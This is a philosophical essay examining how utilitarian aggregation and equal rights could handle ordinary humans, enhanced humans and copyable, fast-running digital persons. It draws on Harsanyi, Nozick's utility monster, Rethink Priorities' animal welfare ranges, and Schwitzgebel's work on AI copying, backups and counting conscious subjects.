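Here u₁(x) is the utility of x for individual 1, and a₁ is the weight on her utility. The constant b is the same for every outcome, so it never affects a choice. The assumptions allow a negative weight, which would make it good to harm that person. Harsanyi noted that one more assumption rules this out, namely that a prospect is better than an alternative if someone prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative. Economists call assumptions of this kind Pareto principles.

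Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain where the plus signs come from. Suppose the ordinary human wants a concert ticket and the dog wants a bone. Under one plan, the town tosses a coin and gives both of them what they want if it lands heads, and neither if it lands tails. Under another, heads gives the human his ticket and tails gives the dog his bone. Each has a half chance of getting what he wants under either plan, so the plans are equally good for each, and by the Pareto principle they are equally good overall. Therefore

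½W(both) + ½W(neither) = ½W(human only) + ½W(dog only).

If we set W(neither) at zero, the value of pleasing both is the value of pleasing the human plus the value of pleasing the dog.

An egalitarian will object that the plans are not equally good, because the two always end up equal under the first plan and never do under the second. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, agrees that anyone who values equality for its own sake has a principled reason to reject this Pareto principle. Another difficulty is that the dog has no opinion about coin tosses. Greaves, like Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, avoids this by taking each ranking to show what is better for an individual, whether or not he has any preference. A guardian could then work out the dog's ranking.

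### The missing weights

The theorem does not determine the weights. Suppose the ordinary human and the digital person must divide the town's electricity on a winter's night. Option A heats the human's house and leaves the digital person's hardware off, option B gives each of them a reduced supply, and option C runs the hardware and leaves the house unheated. The human's utilities for A, B and C are 1, 0.6 and 0, and the digital person's are 0, 0.6 and 1. With equal weights, the totals are 1, 1.2 and 1, so B is best.

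Multiplying the digital person's utilities by 100 changes the totals to 1, 60.6 and 100, which makes C best. Both sets of numbers describe her equally well, since on either scale she is indifferent between B and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of C and a 40 per cent chance of A. No choice she makes could show that one scale is right, just as no change in the weather could show that Celsius is right and Fahrenheit wrong.

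If her weight is w times the human's, the totals are 1, 0.6 + 0.6w, and w. B has the highest total only if w is between two-thirds and one and a half. Below that range the human gets all the electricity, and above it she does. Choosing the compromise therefore depends on knowing w to within a factor of about two.

The idea that everyone should count equally helps only once we know what would count as equal. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk state the idea as a principle of impartiality, that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Greaves accepts that without some such principle, Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism. Adding the principle to Harsanyi's assumptions puts everybody on one scale, but it presupposes that we can already tell when a human and a digital person are at the same level.

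One could refuse to compare minds at all, as many economists have since the 1930s, but the town must still decide how to use its electricity. If it chooses B, it acts as though w were between two-thirds and one and a half. Harsanyi emphasized this point and compared it to betting, where a person with consistent preferences acts as if she had assigned probabilities to things she knows nothing about. The comparison is a good one, but it shows only that the town will use some weight. It doesn't show which weight to use, since any weight would be consistent.

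### Where a common scale might come from

Harsanyi thought that comparisons between people were factual claims, though hard to get right. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi 2008), he supposed that psychological laws determine how much satisfaction anyone gets from a given position. If A stands for a person's resources and R for everything about her genes, upbringing and experience that affects her tastes, her utility is V(A, R). The function V is the same for everyone, so people with the same resources differ in utility only if they differ in R. He admitted that nobody knows the form of V, and that our guesses are worst for people from very different backgrounds. He also allowed that some comparisons may be impossible. For example, if a group claims to get intense pleasure from obscure abstract art that he does not enjoy, he may have no way of telling whether they are deceiving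 themselves.

He thought such cases too rare to matter much, but they would be common in a varied population. One set of laws plausibly covers all humans, and perhaps all mammals. Whether it would also cover a digital person depends on how her builders made her. Among humans, we can also presume that if two people are alike in every observable way, neither enjoys things far more than the other, because we have no reason to suppose otherwise. In a note to his 1955 paper, Harsanyi concedes that this presumption is weaker when the two differ in some observable way, such as sex, even without evidence that the difference affects their enjoyment. It would be weaker still between a human and a digital person, who differ in almost every observable way.

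Another approach gives each mind an equal say by adjusting its scale, without making any claim about what anyone feels. In the simplest version, each mind's worst option gets 0 and its best gets 1. The original numbers in the heating example already have this form, which is why B looked like a fair compromise. But suppose someone adds option D, burning down the human's house. The human puts D at −9 on his old scale, and the digital person rates it the same as A. When the town rescales the human's utilities to run from 0 to 1 again, his values for A, B and C become 1, 0.96 and 0.9. The totals are now 1, 1.56 and 1.9, so C wins. The human loses his heating because someone added an option that nobody wanted.

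William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord argued in 2020 for equalising variance instead, which measures how spread out a mind's utilities are across all the options. Suppose the town has a hundred possible sites for a park. The enhanced human gives one site 1 and the rest 0, while the ordinary human gives fifty sites 1 and the rest 0. Their ranges are equal, but the standard deviation is about 0.1 for her utilities and 0.5 for his. Equalising variance therefore multiplies her utilities by about five relative to his. The rationale is that someone who cares about a single site would otherwise have very little influence over the result. But the result then depends on how the town lists the options, since dividing her favourite site into ten plots would change the variance.

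In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) object that all such methods might give a digital thermostat the same weight as a complex mind, and that they ignore the feelings people ordinarily use to judge how strong a desire is. These objections seem decisive if the aim is to add up welfare. If the only choice is who gets the morphine, equalising scales gives a person with a mild headache as much weight as a person with a crushed hand. Equalising makes better sense as a voting rule, where the aim is to share out influence.

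A third approach tries to find a unit of feeling. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed counting the smallest increases in pleasure that a person can notice. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, uses the same unit to argue that economists can compare different people's welfare, and *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* defends this approach as a version of "one person one vote" adjusted for people's needs. On this view, someone who can distinguish twice as many steps between misery and joy has twice as much at stake.

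Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that this assumes each noticeable step is worth the same amount of well-being to everybody. That assumption is doubtful even among humans, since a wine taster who notices finer differences than her husband may not enjoy dinner more. It is more doubtful for a digital person. An engineer might let her distinguish a thousand levels of pleasure where she used to distinguish ten, without making the highest level any more pleasant. Her claim on the town's electricity would become a hundred times as large.

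### Pigs, chickens and shrimp

The most detailed attempt to estimate real differences in welfare concerns farm animals. In 2023 Bob Fischer and colleagues at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, published estimates of the welfare ranges of eleven species. An animal's welfare range is the distance between the best and the worst that it can feel, measured on a scale where the human range is 1.

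They assumed that welfare consists of pleasure and pain, and that the same amount of welfare matters equally whoever has it. They then listed more than ninety traits that might bear on how intensely an animal can feel, such as play, responses to painkillers and learning from punishment, and searched the scientific literature for evidence of each. Since nobody knows how such traits translate into intensity, they used several models. Some simply counted traits, and others gave more weight to certain groups of them. They combined the models, discounted the results for the chance that the animal feels nothing, and ran simulations to see how much the results varied.

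| Animal | Low estimate (5th percentile) | Median | High estimate (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 |
| Chicken | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 |
| Octopus | 0.004 | 0.213 | 1.471 |
| Bee | 0 | 0.071 | 0.461 |
| Shrimp | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 |

On the median figures, moving three chickens from the worst state they can feel to the best would do about as much good as doing the same for one human. This does not show whether killing a human is worse than killing a chicken, because their lives differ in length and perhaps in moral status, which the next section discusses.

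The estimates are very uncertain. The pig's high estimate is about 200 times its low one. The compromise over the heating held only if the scale was right to within a factor of about two, but many decisions need less precision. If a cheap change to cages would spare a million chickens much pain, it may be worth making even if the true figure is a tenth of the median estimate.

Critics have attacked the method as well as the precision. Someone who thinks that knowledge and friendship are good in themselves will say that humans have more at stake than pleasure and pain. Fischer answered that a man with many friends and achievements would still be doing very badly if he were being tortured, so these other goods cannot be large enough to change the comparison completely. His answer is reasonable for torture but less convincing for ordinary days.

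Counting traits is harder to defend. There is no obvious reason why an animal with twice as many traits should feel twice as much. A simple animal might need stronger pain than a clever one, because it cannot work out that fire is dangerous. Counting neurons instead would give a chicken, with roughly 220 million in its brain to a human's 86 billion or so, a range of about 0.003, a hundredth of the median estimate. But the link between neurons and intensity of feeling is no clearer. *Mind and Value*, a research agenda from the Global Priorities Institute, lists as open questions the relevance of neurons and of cognitive complexity, and whether the range is the right thing to measure.

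The essayist Brian Tomasik has also pointed out that averaging over the uncertainty gives different results depending on whose range is the unit. Suppose a chicken's range is equally likely to be the same as a human's or a hundredth of it. The average is 0.505, so a human counts for about two chickens. But if we take the chicken's range as the unit, the human's is equally likely to be 1 or 100, with an average of 50.5, so a human counts for about fifty chickens. The evidence is the same in both calculations. Using the human range as the unit seems natural to humans because they know their own feelings directly, but a digital person could give the same reason for using hers.

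The traits on the list would also be poor evidence about her. When an animal limps or guards a wound, that suggests pain partly because the animal did not learn the behavior by studying others in pain. Software trained on human writing might show many of the listed traits whether or not it felt anything.

### The utility monster

Even if somebody solved the problem of comparison, adding would face an objection that Robert Nozick made in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a utility monster, a being that gains far more from whatever others give up than they lose by it. If the aim is the largest total, everyone else should give the monster everything they have and, if necessary, let it eat them.

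Nozick's utility monster is harder to dismiss once someone describes what it might be like. Shulman and Bostrom describe nine ways in which digital minds might come close to being one. They call such a being a "super-beneficiary", since "monster" is a disparaging name for a being with an exceptionally good life. One way is to use less energy. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could keep ten digital minds alive for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Another is speed, which the town's digital person already has.

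Intensity could add to this. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution gave humans pains more intense than their pleasures because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, whereas no single meal can improve them nearly as much. An engineer designing a mind would not have to copy that imbalance. If welfare consists in getting what one wants, she could also build a mind whose only desire, that there be at least fourteen stars, is already satisfied.

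Some of these minds would be more demanding as a group than individually. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate individual and collective demands, since fast copying makes digital minds numerous without making any one of them better at turning resources into well-being. The objection is fair, and the distinction affects which replies to the utility monster will work. Derek Parfit had already observed that a life millions of times better than ours is hard to imagine, while a population millions of times larger is not.

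The simplest reply is to accept the result. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, worry that our intuitions about utility monsters may be no better than our intuitions about quantum physics, since both developed from experience with familiar things. Richard Yetter Chappell (2021) gave a more specific reason for doubt. He imagined a monster that begins in terrible suffering, which others could relieve with small sacrifices. Most people then find it much less absurd that the others should make those sacrifices. This weakens Nozick's example, though it may only show that people care more about relieving misery than about adding to bliss. And if our intuitions about strange minds are unreliable, the intuition that a larger total is always better is unreliable too.

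Someone who rejects the result could cap how much any one being's utility counts. Suppose the cap is 10, and the digital person can either have 10 for certain or take a gamble with equal chances of 30 and 0. The gamble averages 15, so it is better for her, and it affects nobody else. But with the cap, the gamble counts for only 5, so the town must refuse it on her behalf. A cap therefore breaks the Pareto principle. It also doesn't stop many copies from having a very large combined total, because each copy would have its own cap. And a cap on suffering would be cruel, because beyond a certain point the town would have no reason to prevent more of it.

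The town could instead discount the digital person's interests by multiplying all of their utilities by a hundredth. Harsanyi's theorem permits this because it leaves the weights open, but the town would have no justification for it. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans over digital minds with equally strong interests would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. The special concern that communities have for their own members would not justify the discount, because a digital person who had worked in the town for years would be a member too.

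Giving priority to the worse off sounds more promising, but how much it helps depends on how strong the priority is. Suppose the town has 100 units of resources, and each unit gives the ordinary human 1 unit of well-being and the digital person 100. Maximising total well-being gives the digital person everything. If the town maximises the sum of the square roots of well-being, so that gains matter more to those who have less, she still gets about 99 units of resources. If it maximises the sum of the logarithms, each gets 50. If it considers only whoever is worse off, it must make their well-being equal, so the human gets about 99. That last rule is vulnerable to a different monster, a being so miserable and so hard to help that it would absorb the whole budget.

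Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that giving priority to the worse off is compatible with Harsanyi's assumptions if utility is itself something like the square root of well-being. But Harsanyi's theorem then links society's aversion to inequality with individual caution, so it must also be better for each individual to be cautious about risks to her own well-being. It is not obvious that a digital person with a thousand years ahead of her should be as cautious as a human with forty.

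Nozick himself concluded that individuals have rights that nobody may violate for the sake of a larger total. A right not to be killed would protect the human from being eaten, but it would not tell us how to spend public money, where nobody has a prior right to a particular share. Shulman and Bostrom's example is a basic income for people whom machines have put out of work. If digital minds multiply and have an equal claim to it, equal payments could fall below what a human needs to survive, even though nobody has attacked or robbed him.

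Shulman and Bostrom also suggest a compromise. If 99.99 per cent of resources went to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans, a utilitarian would get nearly everything she wanted. Humans might do almost as well as if they had all the resources, provided that digital minds had made the world vastly richer. The arrangement would be hard to sustain, because a strict utilitarian would later have a reason to take the remaining 0.01 per cent. It also wouldn't help in a poor town, where 0.01 per cent of the electricity would be too little to meet people's needs.

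### When beliefs differ as well

So far we have assumed that everyone agrees about how likely things are. The members of a varied population might well disagree, since they have different senses, memories and powers of reasoning. This makes it harder to add up their interests, even if their utilities are on a common scale.

Suppose the town could replace its generator with one that works well for the ordinary human in a mild winter and for the digital person in a cold one. Whoever the weather favours gains 1 and the other loses 2. The human is 90 per cent sure that the winter will be mild, and the digital person is 90 per cent sure that it will be cold. Each expects to gain 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7, so both want the new generator. But their gains and losses add up to −1 in either kind of winter, so if the town gives them equal weight, it will reject the only plan they agree on, however likely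 it thinks a cold winter is.

Giving one of them much more weight could solve the problem for this plan, but other plans would then cause the same problem. In 1979 Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved a general result about groups that combine their members' probabilities and utilities separately and then maximise expected utility. Such a group cannot always respect its members' unanimous preferences unless it takes its probabilities from a single member. Philippe Mongin showed in 1995 that the problem remains even if beliefs and values are not combined separately. If the members' beliefs and values are varied enough, no group that maximises expected utility can follow every unanimous preference and still give weight to more than one member.

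Most people who see the generator example want to give up the Pareto principle, at least where people agree on a choice only because their beliefs conflict. Greaves reports an argument by Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that individuals have authority over their own tastes but not over the facts. The town could therefore follow unanimous preferences only when its members also agree on the probabilities, and otherwise use its own best estimates, which would lead it to turn down the generator. This seems right when the disagreement is about the weather, but it gives a lot of power to whoever makes the town's estimates.

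The town could instead keep the Pareto principle and add up what each member expects to gain by her own estimate. The total is then 1.4, and the town buys the generator. This gives up expected utility theory for the group, because the town prefers a plan it knows will turn out worse in either kind of winter. Or the town could let one member decide everything, which is consistent but ignores the other members.

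The remaining way to avoid the problem is to drop the assumption that beliefs differ, by sharing evidence until everyone agrees about the winter. A good forecast might be enough to bring the ordinary human and the digital person into agreement. Agreement with the enhanced human is harder, because she may know that the winter will be cold but be unable to explain how she knows in terms the others can follow. If they take her word for it, everyone agrees, but only because the group now gets its probabilities from one member.

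## Can equal rights cover beings with greater abilities or no fixed number?

Rights might protect the ordinary human without anyone having to compare pleasures or probabilities. If he, the enhanced human and the digital person each have one vote, one share of the town's benefits and a right not to be killed, it doesn't matter who would enjoy the electricity most. But equal rights require a reason to ignore differences in ability and a way to count persons, which human societies have with almost no effort. Without such a reason, the enhanced human could ask why she has only one vote.

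Philosophers discuss differences in ability mainly in terms of moral status. A being has moral status if its interests count for its own sake, as a dog's do. On a scalar view, a being's status rises with the capacity that grounds it, such as reasoning or the ability to feel pleasure and pain. On a threshold view, all beings above a certain level of the capacity have equal status. John Rawls illustrates the threshold view in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) with the points inside a circle, which are all equally inside it even though some are nearer the centre.

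The scalar view explains why people would rescue a child before a dog, but it is hard to keep it from ranking humans too. As Schwitzgebel points out in *Superhuman Moral Standing*, we don't normally say that people with intense moods deserve more consideration than calm people because they feel more joy and suffering, or that highly rational people deserve more than the rest of us. Believers in human equality therefore tend to prefer a threshold.

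### Persons and post-persons

Allen Buchanan, an American philosopher, defended a threshold view in "Moral Status and Human Enhancement" (2009). He was responding to the fear that drugs or genetic changes could turn some people into post-persons, hypothetical beings with a higher moral status than persons. Researchers kill mice to find cures for humans, but almost nobody thinks they may kill one human to find a cure for others, even if it would save more lives. The fear is that ordinary people might rank below post-persons roughly as mice rank below people.

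Buchanan thought that personhood was a threshold and doubted that there was a higher one. On his account, persons are, roughly, beings who can act on reasons and answer to one another for what they do. Doing this better does not make someone more of a person, so enhancement could make people cleverer without raising their status. He also argued that even if post-persons, beings above a higher threshold, did appear, ordinary people would keep their present rights, because those rights depend on what ordinary people themselves are like.

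David DeGrazia, another American philosopher, replied in 2012 that accepting a threshold of this kind gives reason to accept a second, higher one. Anyone who thinks persons outrank dogs because of their mental capacities already accepts that a large enough difference in capacity makes a difference in status. If beings appeared whose minds were as far beyond ours as ours are beyond a dog's, it would be arbitrary to insist that nothing could outrank us.

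DeGrazia tentatively defended an "Interests Model", as Douglas (2012) explains in *Self-serving bias and the structure of moral status*. On this model, all sentient beings have the same moral status, but we owe more to those with more or stronger interests. We should normally save a human before a dog because the human has more to lose, not because humans have higher status. The model leaves no room for post-persons, but it may not help ordinary humans much. A digital person with a thousand years of plans would have more to lose than an ordinary human, so she could win every conflict between them even though their status is equal.

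The philosopher Nicholas Agar thought that post-persons, beings with a higher moral status than persons, were possible, and that our inability to describe what would give them that status was no evidence against them. A being that lacks the capacity a status depends on cannot understand that capacity, just as a mouse cannot understand what it is to answer for one's actions. He also argued by induction that there are probably statuses above ours, since there are already statuses above those of a stone and a mouse. The induction is weak because it rests on very few levels, all of them defined by humans, who hold the highest. His point about the mouse is stronger, because we should expect to be unable to describe a higher status whether or not one exists.

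Buchanan answered DeGrazia in the same year. He remained unconvinced that there could be a higher status, though he called his own position tentative.

### Can there be only one threshold?

Whether Buchanan can rank humans above dogs without ranking post-persons above humans depends on what his threshold requires. Suppose it requires a reasoning score of 100, and a dog scores 5, an ordinary human 120 and an enhanced human 3,000. Nothing about the scale explains why passing 100 should matter enormously and passing 1,000 not at all. The choice of 100 is also suspicious because the people who made it all score slightly above it.

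Buchanan's position is stronger if the threshold is the ability to take part in a relationship of mutual accountability. If two people can each demand reasons from the other and answer for what they do, neither outranks the other in this respect, even if one argues much better. The dog cannot take part in such a relationship, so the threshold still separates him from the humans.

But mutual accountability may also fail when one person has much greater abilities. The enhanced human can judge the ordinary human's excuses, while he often cannot follow hers and has to take her on trust. Although patients cannot follow their surgeons' reasoning either, they can hold surgeons to account with the help of other surgeons. The ordinary human could do the same only if there were other enhanced humans whom he had reason to trust, and the town has just one.

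Infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities cannot take part either. Schwitzgebel mentions two ways to include them. One is to set the threshold low enough that they pass it, but a threshold that includes newborns would probably include dogs too. The other is to appeal to their membership of humanity, which would protect every human. But a digital person who lost most of her ability to reason in an accident would lose a status that a human with the same injury would keep.

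The political philosopher Ian Carter gave a different reason for ignoring ability in "Respect and the Basis of Equality" (2011). He argued that respect involves treating people as opaque, which means that once someone has passed the minimum, we should decline to measure how rational she is. This explains why equality doesn't require people to be equally able. But a government can decline to measure people's abilities only while the differences are modest. If the enhanced human persuades the ordinary human to sign away his house, a court must compare their minds to decide how well he understood her.

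There may not even be a single scale on which to set a threshold. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that general intelligence is not a single capacity, and that AI systems are likely to combine superhuman ability in some areas with subhuman performance in others. A digital person might prove theorems that no human could follow and yet be unable to tell when a friend was lying to her. Someone would have to decide which abilities mattered before she could count as a post-person, or even as a person.

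Schwitzgebel describes three ways a being might have higher standing than humans. One is to have much more of something that already matters, such as happiness or rationality. A threshold for equal status rules this out, unless the being has so much more that the difference becomes one of kind. Even with equal status, though, its interests could carry more weight in practice, as on DeGrazia's model.

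A being with greater abilities might instead have an entirely new capacity that humans cannot conceive of. Pluralism makes equality harder to defend in this case. Someone who thinks that only pleasure and pain ground moral standing can insist that no other capacity would count. But if standing has several grounds, as a pluralist may well think, there is no clear reason to suppose that humans already have all of them. Even if everyone above a certain threshold of reasoning has equal standing on that ground, there could be another ground with its own threshold. Buchanan can show at most that having more of the capacities humans already have would not give anyone higher moral standing.

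In the remaining case, a being might have extra standing because it is not clearly one person or many, even if it has no superior capacity. This raises the problem of counting, but we first consider how much ordinary people would lose if post-persons were possible after all.

### What ordinary people might lose

Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, argues that Buchanan's response fails. One difficulty for the claim that ordinary people would keep their rights is that a right not to be killed is seldom absolute. Most people think it could give way in a bad enough catastrophe. If a post-person's death were a graver loss than a person's, more situations would count as bad enough. An ordinary person's right would then protect them less often, even though its basis had not changed.

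Douglas also responds to the fear of post-persons by suggesting that, even if ordinary people became less immune to permissible harm, the overall distribution of immunity need not be worse. Suppose we measure immunity by how many lives must be at stake before it is permissible to kill someone. At present the figure is 1,000 for each of four humans and 2 for a dog. After two of the humans become post-persons, it is 5,000 for each of them, 900 for each of the other two and still 2 for the dog. The average has risen and the worst-off member has lost nothing. The two unenhanced humans can still complain that they are less safe and lower in rank, but someone who accepts the dog's position will find it hard to find a principle that supports this complaint.

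Agar thought creating post-persons would be wrong because they would have great moral needs that nobody is obliged to bring into existence. Douglas, who is sympathetic to the claim that post-persons are possible, replied in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed* (2012) that if post-persons cured ordinary people's diseases, for example, that might make up for ordinary people's slightly greater risk of being sacrificed. This reply is reasonable if the people at risk also get the cure, but less so if the cure goes to a different group.

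Agar's point about the mouse also implies that if ordinary people could never understand what raises someone above them, they could never tell whether a newcomer had it. The enhanced human might claim an indescribable capacity that entitles her to priority, whether or not she had one. That gives the town a good reason to treat everybody who can ask for rights as equals, even if some of them are not. But this policy would rest on the town's ignorance, and it would not help decide how many equals there are.

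### One being with a million votes

Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine an AI with human-level reasoning and feelings that can divide and merge at will. On 1 November it divides into a million beings, all with the same memories and values, and each claims an unemployment benefit of one cookie. The next day, all million vote. On 3 November they merge back into one being, who remembers what each of them did, owns a million cookies and looks forward to its candidate taking office.

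The example of the digital person's 256 copies already showed that equal shares conflict with free copying. In this case, by the end of the week, the million have merged into one being with a million times as much as anybody else. The result looks like fraud, although nobody has lied. Each of the million was a person out of work who would have had a strong complaint if the town had turned her away.

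The town could require beings that merge to return any cookies above one person's entitlement, but this wouldn't work for votes, because an election result can't be returned. Forbidding mergers wouldn't help either, because a million copies with the same values would vote for the same candidate even if they stayed separate.

Many rights can be respected without knowing how many people the being is. Nobody may torture her, for example, whether she is one person or a million. The number matters when rights are shares of something limited, such as votes, public money or seats on a council. Much of a morality of individual rights therefore still applies in this example, though policing costs more when there are a million people to protect instead of one.

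One solution is to give each original person a single vote, which her copies must divide among themselves. This would be fair to her neighbours when the copies are made, but it might be very unfair to the copies twenty years later. *Strange Intelligence* (2026), a draft paper by Schwitzgebel, assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems can be conscious and works through a series of such cases. An excerpt he posted as *New in Draft* describes Shriya, an AI person who loves science and hates housework. She copies herself so that one of her can go to the laboratory while the other stays at home with the baby. The copy soon has different habits and friends, and perhaps different politics. If the copy has only half a vote and no money of her own, Shriya has created an oppressed duplicate of herself.

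Schwitzgebel instead considers making new copies wait before they can vote, since a wealthy AI might otherwise make a million duplicates just in time for an election. Eighteen years seems too long for copies that are already mature adults, but seven is a typical wait for immigrants who want to become citizens. He also considers letting each AI person copy herself only once a year. But if every copy does the same, the population doubles every year and is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as large after ten years.

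We can combine the two restrictions. If nobody dies, the voters after t years are those who already existed seven years earlier, so their number is 2ᵗ⁻⁷ times the original population. One person would become 1,024 after ten years, and only eight of them could vote. Seven years later, all 1,024 could. The wait delays the growth in voters without slowing it. It also leaves 127 of every 128 AIs without a vote at any given time, which is hard to call equality.

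The town seems unable to combine equal votes for all adult persons, freedom to copy oneself, and a guarantee that nobody can multiply her own political power at will. Human democracies come close to having all three because children take years to grow up and often vote against their parents, whereas a copy is an adult immediately and votes the same way as the original.

### Speed and death

Differences in how fast AIs run make equal treatment ambiguous even when everyone agrees how many persons there are. Schwitzgebel imagines an AI person who saves money by running her duplicates at a tenth or a hundredth of human speed. He asks whether they would deserve a hundredth of the votes, or prison sentences a hundred times as long.

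Suppose the town holds elections every four years. A voter who thought at a hundredth of human speed would experience about two weeks between elections, and one who thought at a hundred times human speed would experience four hundred years. A ten-year prison sentence would feel like five weeks to the slow person and a thousand years to the fast one. It seems clear that a punishment should depend on how much time the prisoner experiences, but protecting the public from a dangerous person depends on how long she is locked up in calendar time. Human societies never had to decide which of these aims a sentence was meant to serve, because prisoners experienced time at the same speed as everyone else.

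In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, Schwitzgebel finds a similar ambiguity in death. In one example, Shriya dies in a parachuting accident and her partner has her restored from a backup made five months earlier. The new Shriya feels as though she fell asleep in March and woke in August, which is more like amnesia than death. But if the latest backup came from her childhood, the restored person would have almost nothing in common with the adult who died. Schwitzgebel suggests that death might become a matter of degree, depending perhaps on how different the restored person is from the one who died.

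This makes a right to equal protection hard to interpret. Suppose firefighters can rescue either two humans or two AI persons with backups from seven months ago. Schwitzgebel thinks they should probably save the humans. If they always do so, though, being irreplaceable becomes a kind of privilege. One could answer that both pairs have an equal claim to protection against equal losses, but the humans stand to lose more. However, a twenty-year-old usually stands to lose more than an eighty-year-old, and many people think firefighters should ignore that.

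Responsibility is no easier to assign. If Shriya committed a crime in July, the Shriya restored from the March backup has no memory of it and can argue that somebody else did it. A reader of the essay replied that the town must punish her anyway, since otherwise people could commit crimes and escape punishment by restoring an earlier version of themselves. This is a good argument for punishing her as a deterrent, but it doesn't show that she deserves it.

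### Persons who overlap

Dividing also causes trouble for theories that aim to maximize welfare without appealing to rights. *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age* (Briggs and Nolan 2015) starts from David Lewis's view that when one person divides into two, there were two persons all along, who shared one body and all their experiences until the division. This view avoids the claim that two different people are both identical to the person they came from.

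Briggs and Nolan then imagine six people sharing a cherry pie. A sixth of the pie gives each of them 32 units of enjoyment, and each further slice gives half as much as the last, so the whole pie would give one eater 32 + 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 63. One of the six announces that doctors will divide her into a hundred people next week. On Lewis's view, a hundred persons already share her body. If she gets the whole pie, each of them gains 31 units, for a total of 3,100, while the other five people lose only 160. Average welfare also rises, from 32 units per person to 60. By either measure, she should get the whole pie, even though she will have digested it before the doctors divide her.

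They also describe a machine that would divide a dying patient into two people, both in pain for their last week. Suppose her life would otherwise be worth 100 units, and the pain reduces this to 51 for each person. The total is 102, so anyone who adds up the welfare of persons must put her through the machine, although both resulting people would have been better off if she had not been divided.

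Briggs and Nolan suggest that the most promising solution for someone who wants to maximise welfare is to count stages of lives instead of persons. The woman at the table is a single stage, so giving her the whole pie produces 63 units, compared with 192 if all six share it. The dying patient's past happiness also counts only once, and a second week of pain no longer looks like a benefit. But the order of events may no longer matter. A life that goes from misery to contentment contains the same moments as one that goes the other way, yet most people would prefer the first.

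This solution is hard to apply in a theory of equal rights. The mistake in the pie case is counting one enjoyment a hundred times, but the million AI voters have a million separate experiences on election day. A vote also belongs to a person, not to a stretch of experience. If the town allotted votes by hours of experience, the digital person would get a hundred times as many as the ordinary human only because she runs faster.

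Perhaps there is sometimes no correct number of conscious subjects. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole*, define a conscious subject as a bundle of experiences that occur together, as when someone tastes a cake while feeling the warmth of her tea. They imagine a conscious AI made up of an orbiting computer and 200 robots on the planet below. If the parts are tightly connected, the AI is plausibly one subject with many bodies. If the links are sparse, there are plausibly 200 subjects, or 201 if the orbiting computer is conscious too.

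Suppose an engineer adds the links one at a time. Either a single link turns many subjects into one, or there is a range of cases in which no whole number of subjects is correct. Schwitzgebel and Nelson think a sudden jump is implausible on most scientific theories of consciousness, since each link changes so little. Integrated information theory is an exception because its mathematics always gives a whole number. Some people object that they cannot imagine what it would be like to be partly one subject and partly two. Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply that these people are trying to imagine a single unified experience of something that is, by definition, not unified.

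Their argument is about conscious subjects, but the law can count persons differently. Some philosophers think that a patient whose brain hemispheres have been surgically separated contains two subjects, yet she has one vote and nobody objects. A town could likewise register the whole network as one citizen. But if the network contained close to 201 subjects, most of them would have no say. If the town counted them separately, the network could gain votes by loosening its links before each election and tightening them afterwards. This would repeat the trick with the million voters without any clear moment of division.

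### Moral judgement outside its range

Schwitzgebel and Garza apply their comparison between moral intuition and intuitive physics to cases of this kind as well as to utility monsters. Common sense about right and wrong developed in a world where only humans could reason at a human level, and they varied only within certain limits. So we should not be surprised if it fails when we apply it to beings who divide, merge or have radically different values.

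When intuitive physics fails, physicists can rely on theories they have tested by measurement. Ethics has no obvious equivalent. Philosophers test moral theories largely by asking whether the results seem acceptable. Many reject the theory that we should maximise pleasure because they find it absurd to give everything to a utility monster. If their intuitions about strange minds are unreliable, they lose that evidence against the theory without gaining any evidence for it.

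The comparison with physics is useful but imperfect. Intuitive physics usually gives one confident answer that turns out to be false, whereas we have two conflicting intuitions about the million voters, that each of them deserves a vote and that one being should not get a million. The conflict shows that something is wrong without any need for measurement. We can also make progress by looking for the assumption behind each intuition, which is fairly easy to find here. We give persons equal votes partly because each usually has her own life and opinions. That suggests where to look for a better rule, but not how different two copies must become before each should have a full vote.

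The argument is also most worrying for people who think that moral facts are entirely independent of us, because their view leaves the most room for error. Schwitzgebel and Garza lean towards the view that there are moral facts, but they offer a partial answer to the worry. On one view of colour, to be brown is just to look brown to ordinary people in normal conditions. Similarly, an act might be right just because ordinary people would approve of it after careful thought. Careful thought could not then go too far wrong. One society might come to give dividing beings one set of rights and another society a different set, and both arrangements could be legitimate once people's judgements had settled around them.

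The proposal's results depend on whose judgements count. If only ordinary humans' judgements count, the digital person has no say in what people owe her. If hers count too, then presumably so do those of her copies, and she could change what most people would approve of after careful thought by copying herself. People would therefore have to decide how to count persons before they could use the proposal to help answer that same question. The proposal works better for questions that don't depend on numbers, such as how a restored person should treat promises she has forgotten, since different societies could reasonably adopt different customs about that.

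Schwitzgebel and Garza also hold that some moral facts would survive any such change. They say it would be a disaster to build large numbers of AIs as self-aware and as capable of joy and suffering as humans, only to torture, enslave or kill them for trivial reasons. This is convincing, and nobody has to know how many AIs there are to see that treating them this way is wrong. But the example covers beings whose feelings are much like ours. It is less clear what it implies about an AI designed to be happy as a slave, or about a copy that exists for an afternoon to think over a decision and does not mind disappearing afterwards.

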